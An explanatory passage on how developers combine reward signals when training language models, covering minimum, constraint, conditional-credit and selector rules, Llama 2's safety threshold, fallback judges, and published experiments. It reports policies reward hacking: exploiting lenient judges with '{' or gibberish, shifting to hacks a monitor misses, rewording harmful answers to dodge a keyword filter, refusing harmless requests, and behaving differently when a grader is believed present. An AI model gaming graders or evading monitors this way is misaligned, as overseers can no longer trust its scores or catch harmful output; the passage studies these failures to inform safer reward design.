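Developers often know which signal matters most. When they do not, Li and colleagues propose a short trial run for each signal. They train a copy of the original model on that signal alone for 300 steps, then measure the copy's per-token KL divergence from the original on its answers to held-out prompts. The signal that moves the model least becomes the main signal. They reason that an exploitable signal tends to push the model towards answers it almost never gave before, such as a bare guess or a constant negative number.

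The correctness reward changed the model least in every test. For the larger Qwen model, the divergence was 1.01 for correctness and 4.18 for brevity. When the researchers measured divergence on the original model's answers instead of the trained copy's, it was 0.68 for correctness and 0.15 for brevity, which would have made brevity the main signal. The original model almost never writes bare guesses, so its answers are of little use for measuring how common such guesses have become in the trained copy.

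The method can choose the wrong signal if the original model already takes the shortcut often. In the two-signal model, if a trial ends with the policy always taking one action, the divergence is −log p, where p is how often the original policy took that action. If the original policy took the shortcut 60% of the time and attempted the task 10% of the time, the divergences would be 0.5 and 2.3, and the method would choose the side signal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the model does not guarantee that a signal reflects what people want.

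### Why the minimum and the constraint failed

The table shows how the rules performed on the larger Qwen model when the side signal rewarded answers under 200 tokens.

| Reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| Conditional credit | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

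Before training, only 0.3% of the model's answers were both correct and short. The minimum gave no reward for long correct solutions, so it did not encourage the model to keep reasoning. A bare guess earned the full reward when it was occasionally right, and the model ended up guessing. Conditional credit gives half the reward for a long correct solution, which probably kept the model reasoning while it learned to shorten its solutions. The model trained this way gave short correct answers much more often, so it did better than the guessing model even when scored by the minimum.

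The training method, adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, maximized correctness while requiring at least half of the answers to be short. The weight on brevity started at 0.5 and changed at each step by 0.05 × (0.5 − share of short answers). The weight rose at first because short answers were rare, and the model learned to guess. Once nearly all answers were short, the weight fell to 0 within about 20 steps, leaving correctness as the only reward. The model never recovered, most likely because it no longer produced the long solutions that training needed to reinforce.

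This is a harsh test of constraints because the limit protected brevity. Safe RLHF puts the limit on safety, the signal its designers most want to protect. A minimum level of correctness might have worked better here.

The rules also differed much less on Llama models, which solved about half of their problems before training. With a brevity limit of 128 tokens, conditional credit gave accuracies of 0.657 and 0.627 on the two models. Accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.62 under the minimum rule and above 0.6 under the constraint. Rewarding correctness alone gave 0.766 on both models, so adding the brevity reward lowered accuracy under every rule.

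### When an answer fools the signals

An answer that gets undeserved high scores on every signal passes all four rules, like the robot that spilled dust. The invented example below scores three answers from 0 to 1. The constraint column shows h − 2(0.7 − s), with a safety limit of 0.7 and a penalty weight of 2. Conditional credit treats safety as the main signal, with a pass mark of 0.7, and gives helpfulness a weight of 1.

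| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Sum | Minimum | Product | Constraint | Conditional credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and honest | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Openly harmful | 1.0 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Harmful, but the safety model misses it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 0.95 |

The sum ranks the openly harmful answer above the honest one, and the other four rules correct this. But all five rules still give the highest reward to the disguised harmful answer. Only the safety model has to make a mistake, because detailed harmful instructions really are helpful to someone who wants them. Taking the minimum makes exploits much rarer when each evaluator must err separately, but it gives no such protection when an exploit deserves its high score from one of them.

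Conditional credit depends especially heavily on its main signal. In Zhao and colleagues' failed run, the judge accepted empty replies. If that judge had supplied the main signal and brevity had been the side signal, with a weight of 1, an empty reply would have scored 1 and a long, correct solution 0.5. Even an exact answer checker has this weakness on a smaller scale, because it accepts lucky guesses, which are usually shorter than sound solutions.

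The safety results are consistent with such errors. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the cost model rated 96.1% of the improved Alpaca model's answers safe, while GPT-4 rated 72.0% safe. The prompts for the GPT-4 evaluation may have been harder, but a policy that had learned to exploit the cost model would also produce this gap. In OpenAI's study, reviewers rated about 10% of the safe-completion model's answers unsafe or borderline unsafe. Some of these ratings may reflect disagreement with OpenAI's policy, and others may reflect violations that the safety model would miss.

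Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that strong optimization can exploit even small flaws like these. The thresholds of Moskovitz and colleagues and the log-sigmoid transformation offer some protection by reducing the reward for very high scores, so a policy gains less by pushing a flawed signal to an extreme. But an answer that exploits the flaws can still receive as much reward as a good one.

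## When a classifier decides which signal applies

Instead of merging signals, some designs use a selector, which is a rule or classifier that decides which single signal scores each answer. For example, a developer might score answers to dangerous requests for safety and all other answers for helpfulness. A selector sorts cases by type, whereas conditional credit depends on whether the answer succeeds. The developer then needs no weights, and helpfulness cannot make up for an unsafe answer to a dangerous request. But the signal that does not apply has no influence, and a policy that can affect the selector's choice can learn to get its answers scored by the more lenient signal.

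### What the selector reads

A policy cannot influence a selector that reads only the user's prompt, at least within a single exchange, because the prompt is complete before the policy writes anything. The selector can still make mistakes, and if it classifies a dangerous request as harmless, training rewards the policy for helping.

If the classifier reads the answer, the policy can directly influence which reward signal applies. Suppose a keyword filter sends every answer containing the word "explosive" to a safety model and all others to a helpfulness model. An answer that uses "the mixture" instead avoids the safety model, and training makes that wording more common if it gets a higher reward.

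If the classifier reads the whole conversation, the policy's earlier replies can influence which signal applies. For example, a user might ask which medicines are dangerous together, and the chatbot might respond by proposing a scene for a crime novel. If the classifier then treats the conversation as fiction, it may apply only the helpfulness reward to the next answer. Training reinforces this steering only if the reward for later answers also counts towards earlier ones, which it doesn't when developers train each reply separately and treat the earlier turns as fixed text.

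No published experiment seems to directly show a policy learning to game a selector between reward signals, whether by rewording an answer or by steering a conversation. The concern is based on how such selectors work and on experiments with similar designs.

### The Llama 2 rule

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a selector that Meta used to train an early family of open chat models. One reward model gave each answer a safety score S and another gave it a helpfulness score H, both between 0 and 1. Meta had also tagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw out unsafe answers. The reward was

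S, if the prompt had a safety tag or S was below 0.15

H, otherwise.

The policy could change S but not the tags, which were fixed in advance. The invented scores below show how the rule treats four answers.

| Answer | Safety S | Helpfulness H | Reward, tagged prompt | Reward, untagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Careful answer | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
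| Risky answer, just above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Risky answer, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On an untagged prompt, raising the risky answer's safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 raises its reward from 0.14 to 0.90. Raising the safety score further adds no reward, and the risky answer, now just above the 0.15 threshold, earns more than the careful one. The policy can learn to produce such answers without being given the threshold, because if some of its answers score just above 0.15 and others just below, training reinforces the ones above.

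Meta applied the logit function, log(x/(1 − x)), to the reward and rescaled the result before using it. On the logit scale, crossing the threshold in this example changes the reward by 4.0 points, about three times as much as raising an answer's helpfulness from 0.70 to 0.90.

The rule can also lower an answer's reward when its safety improves. If an answer has a helpfulness score of 0.05, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 lowers its reward from 0.14 to 0.05. This never happens when the reward is the minimum or the product of the two scores.

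The threshold also missed many unsafe answers that had not been optimized to pass it. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low. On untagged prompts, the rule would have scored the other 45% on helpfulness alone.

Meta looked for signs of overoptimization by comparing its reward models with a more general one trained on open preference data. It found no divergence, and suggested that repeatedly updating the models might have helped. It also limited training to 200 to 400 iterations and used a KL penalty. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison was not designed to detect safety scores clustering just above the threshold. Plotting safety scores on untagged prompts over the course of training would test for this more directly. For now, the concern about gaming the Llama 2 threshold is based only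 on the design.

### Learning to stay on the lenient side

The closest experimental evidence involves monitors that look for cheating. A monitor works like a selector when flagged answers receive a penalty and all others receive the ordinary reward. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) and the accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), describe policies trained with GRPO that could earn reward by doing the task or by hacking. A classifier flagged hacks but was deliberately designed to miss some of them. When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the policies switched to the hacks it missed and used them at a high rate.

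This failure occurred in training, but the researchers built in the blind spot and used only small models and simple monitors. The experiment shows that training can exploit a gap in a classifier that decides which reward applies, but not how often a developer's own classifier would have a gap that a policy could find.

Hu and colleagues propose a method that limits where the model stores what it learns from hacks. When the classifier flags a hack, the method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. Because the method doesn't penalize flagged hacks, the model gets no extra reward for escaping detection. In their experiments, the method could prevent even hacks that the classifier had missed.

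A policy can also learn during training which features a scoring rule depends on. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers added deliberate errors to an answer checker. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), the policy learned to answer in Chinese when the checker rejected correct answers in English. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. These errors were in a single scorer, but a selector that relied on language or keywords would give the policy a similar opportunity.

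In the same experiments, the researchers also switched between the flawed checker and a correct one on a fixed schedule, which the policy could not affect. When they used the correct checker every 10 steps, learning was delayed rather than permanently stalled. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every 2 steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. A fixed schedule works much like a weighted average over time, so strongly exploiting one scorer can still raise the policy's average reward.

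### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Choosing the signal based on the prompt alone avoids the jump in the Llama 2 rule. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about safety before answering. They took harmful and harmless prompts from different sources, so they knew in advance which reward to use.

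For harmful prompts, a moderation tool rated the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1 in several categories. The reward was 1 if the highest rating, m, was below 0.1, and 1 − m otherwise. Crossing this threshold changes the reward by only about 0.1, so there is much less to gain from crossing it than from crossing the Llama 2 threshold. For harmless prompts, the reward came from a general preference model. In both cases, the reward was 0 if the answer's reasoning was not in the required format.

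When trained on harmful prompts alone, the model soon earned nearly the full reward, but its responses became much shorter and it began to refuse even harmless requests. The Qwen Team also saw this failure with a safety-only reward. The moderation tool assessed only the answer, so a refusal, a blank response or an irrelevant remark could earn the full reward. The paper gives the example of answering a question about making a Molotov cocktail with "Cocktails are sweet".

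Adding harmless prompts with their own reward corrected much of this, especially when some of those prompts sounded dangerous. The reward for harmful prompts still gave a thoughtful answer no more credit than a bare refusal. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues relied on the model applying to harmful prompts the reasoning it had practised on harmless ones. A policy that kept its behaviour on the two kinds of prompt completely separate would lose this benefit.

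The researchers also tried using the general preference model as the reward for harmful prompts. They compared how well the resulting models resisted four attack methods and how often they answered harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The two designs offered similar trade-offs between safety and refusals. When the researchers varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, separate rewards covered a wider range of trade-offs, including safer models that refused more. A combination of both designs gave an equivalent trade-off. Choosing between rewards therefore gave developers more control over the balance, but did not clearly produce a better model at a given balance.

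### Judges that get a second look

A fallback design runs an exact checker first and consults a learned judge only if the checker rejects the answer. The answer earns the reward if either accepts it. With yes-or-no verdicts, this is the same as taking the maximum of the two scores, which has the opposite effect from taking the minimum.

Suppose the exact checker accepts 1 in 1,000 wrong answers, the judge accepts 1 in 20, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to accept would let through 1 wrong answer in 20,000. The fallback lets through about 1 in 20, almost the same as using only the judge, the weaker check. An exact checker and a learned judge make different kinds of mistakes, which would help if an answer had to satisfy both, but a fallback lets a policy exploit either kind.

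Developers accept this risk because exact checkers reject many correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three checkers on mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. For instance, a checker might not recognize that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers when the models were stronger or the problems were harder.

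Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. Training with the exact checker alone raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter judge as a fallback raised the score to 57.3, with no sign of reward hacking, but increased training time by about 26%.

They next fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. On a fixed test set of answers that the exact checker had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But the policy trained with it reached only 55.6 at its best. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from the verdicts of GPT-4o, the held-out evaluator, and the policy later collapsed. It had learned to output a single symbol such as "{", or long strings of gibberish. The exact checker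 rejected these answers and so passed them to the judge, which accepted them.

This is the clearest case of a fallback failing in training. Any answer that the exact checker rejected went to the judge, so the failure shows that the policy exploited the judge, but not that it learned to manipulate the selector.

### Why only one of the judges failed

The original judge was vulnerable too. In a separate test, empty symbols fooled it on 23.6% of problems, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge.

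Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more exact explanation. They multiply how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, this gives

expected rewarded exploits per step = 256 × (share of answers with the pattern) × (judge's acceptance rate).

The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of the problems and the original judge on 13%. If 2% of a policy's answers are just this symbol, those answers earn about 3.2 rewards per step from the fine-tuned judge and 0.7 from the original. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern that started below 1.92 rewards per step. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original judge in one of three.

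Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. With GRPO's rescaling as Lyu and colleagues applied it, an empty answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight answers to earn a reward, but 0.54 if it is one of six that do. An exact checker also rejects the most answers on hard problems, so a fallback judge would decide more of the rewards there.

In these runs, the judge was the only source of reward, and Lyu and colleagues had already trained the exploits into the policy. Without that earlier training, no exploit took hold within 300 steps. Still, their formula suggests why an exact checker gives little protection when the judge is the fallback. The checker rejects "{" but then sends it to the judge, so the expected number of rewarded exploits stays the same.

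### Safer fallbacks

A more robust judge is one remedy. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict without writing reasoning first. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts, and performance did not collapse. They suggest that a judge's written reasoning gives an exploit more to influence, although xVerify-3B was also trained differently from the other judges.

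A judge that takes little compute can still be useful if its errors are hard to exploit. *TinyV* (2025) describes a small model trained to recognize correct answers that an exact checker has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, it improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. The researchers did not report how often it accepted wrong answers, which matters most for a fallback's security.

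Developers can also use the judge less often. Gupta and Joshi's VeriGate uses a model that scores individual reasoning steps, but only when every answer in a group has failed. Using that kind of model as the main reward had led to hacking, but this arrangement avoided it. If any answer is correct, the model is not used, so an empty answer cannot earn as much by exploiting it. The policy could still learn to exploit the model when all the answers are wrong.

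*Gaia2* (2026) tested AI agents with a checker that used a language model for some of its judgements. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the language model to accept failed attempts. An extra check on the style of the output stopped this, because the agent had to pass this check as well as the original one, rather than either of them.

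### When the policy recognizes the grader

A policy that cannot change the selector's choice may still learn to predict it. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues found that their trained model's internal activity separated attack prompts from harmless ones more clearly than the comparison models' did. This separation is useful for safety, but it also indicates which reward applies. A policy could use it to learn a different exploit for each grader, such as refusing when it predicts a safety score and flattering the user when it predicts a helpfulness score.

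In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader or the developer.

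They applied this test at several points during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model increasingly followed the grader as training went on, while its preference between other authorities changed much less. Its honesty also came to depend more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a related pattern in August 2026. They deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. This model cheated on graded tasks. Otherwise, it behaved about as well as the ordinary model, unless the researchers made it clear that a grader was present.

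Both studies found that behaviour depended on what a model believed about grading, but neither tested a classifier that chooses between reward signals. The prediction that a policy would learn a separate exploit for each signal therefore still rests on reasoning about the design. If a policy did learn separate exploits, tests that resembled one kind of training prompt could miss the exploits it used on other kinds.
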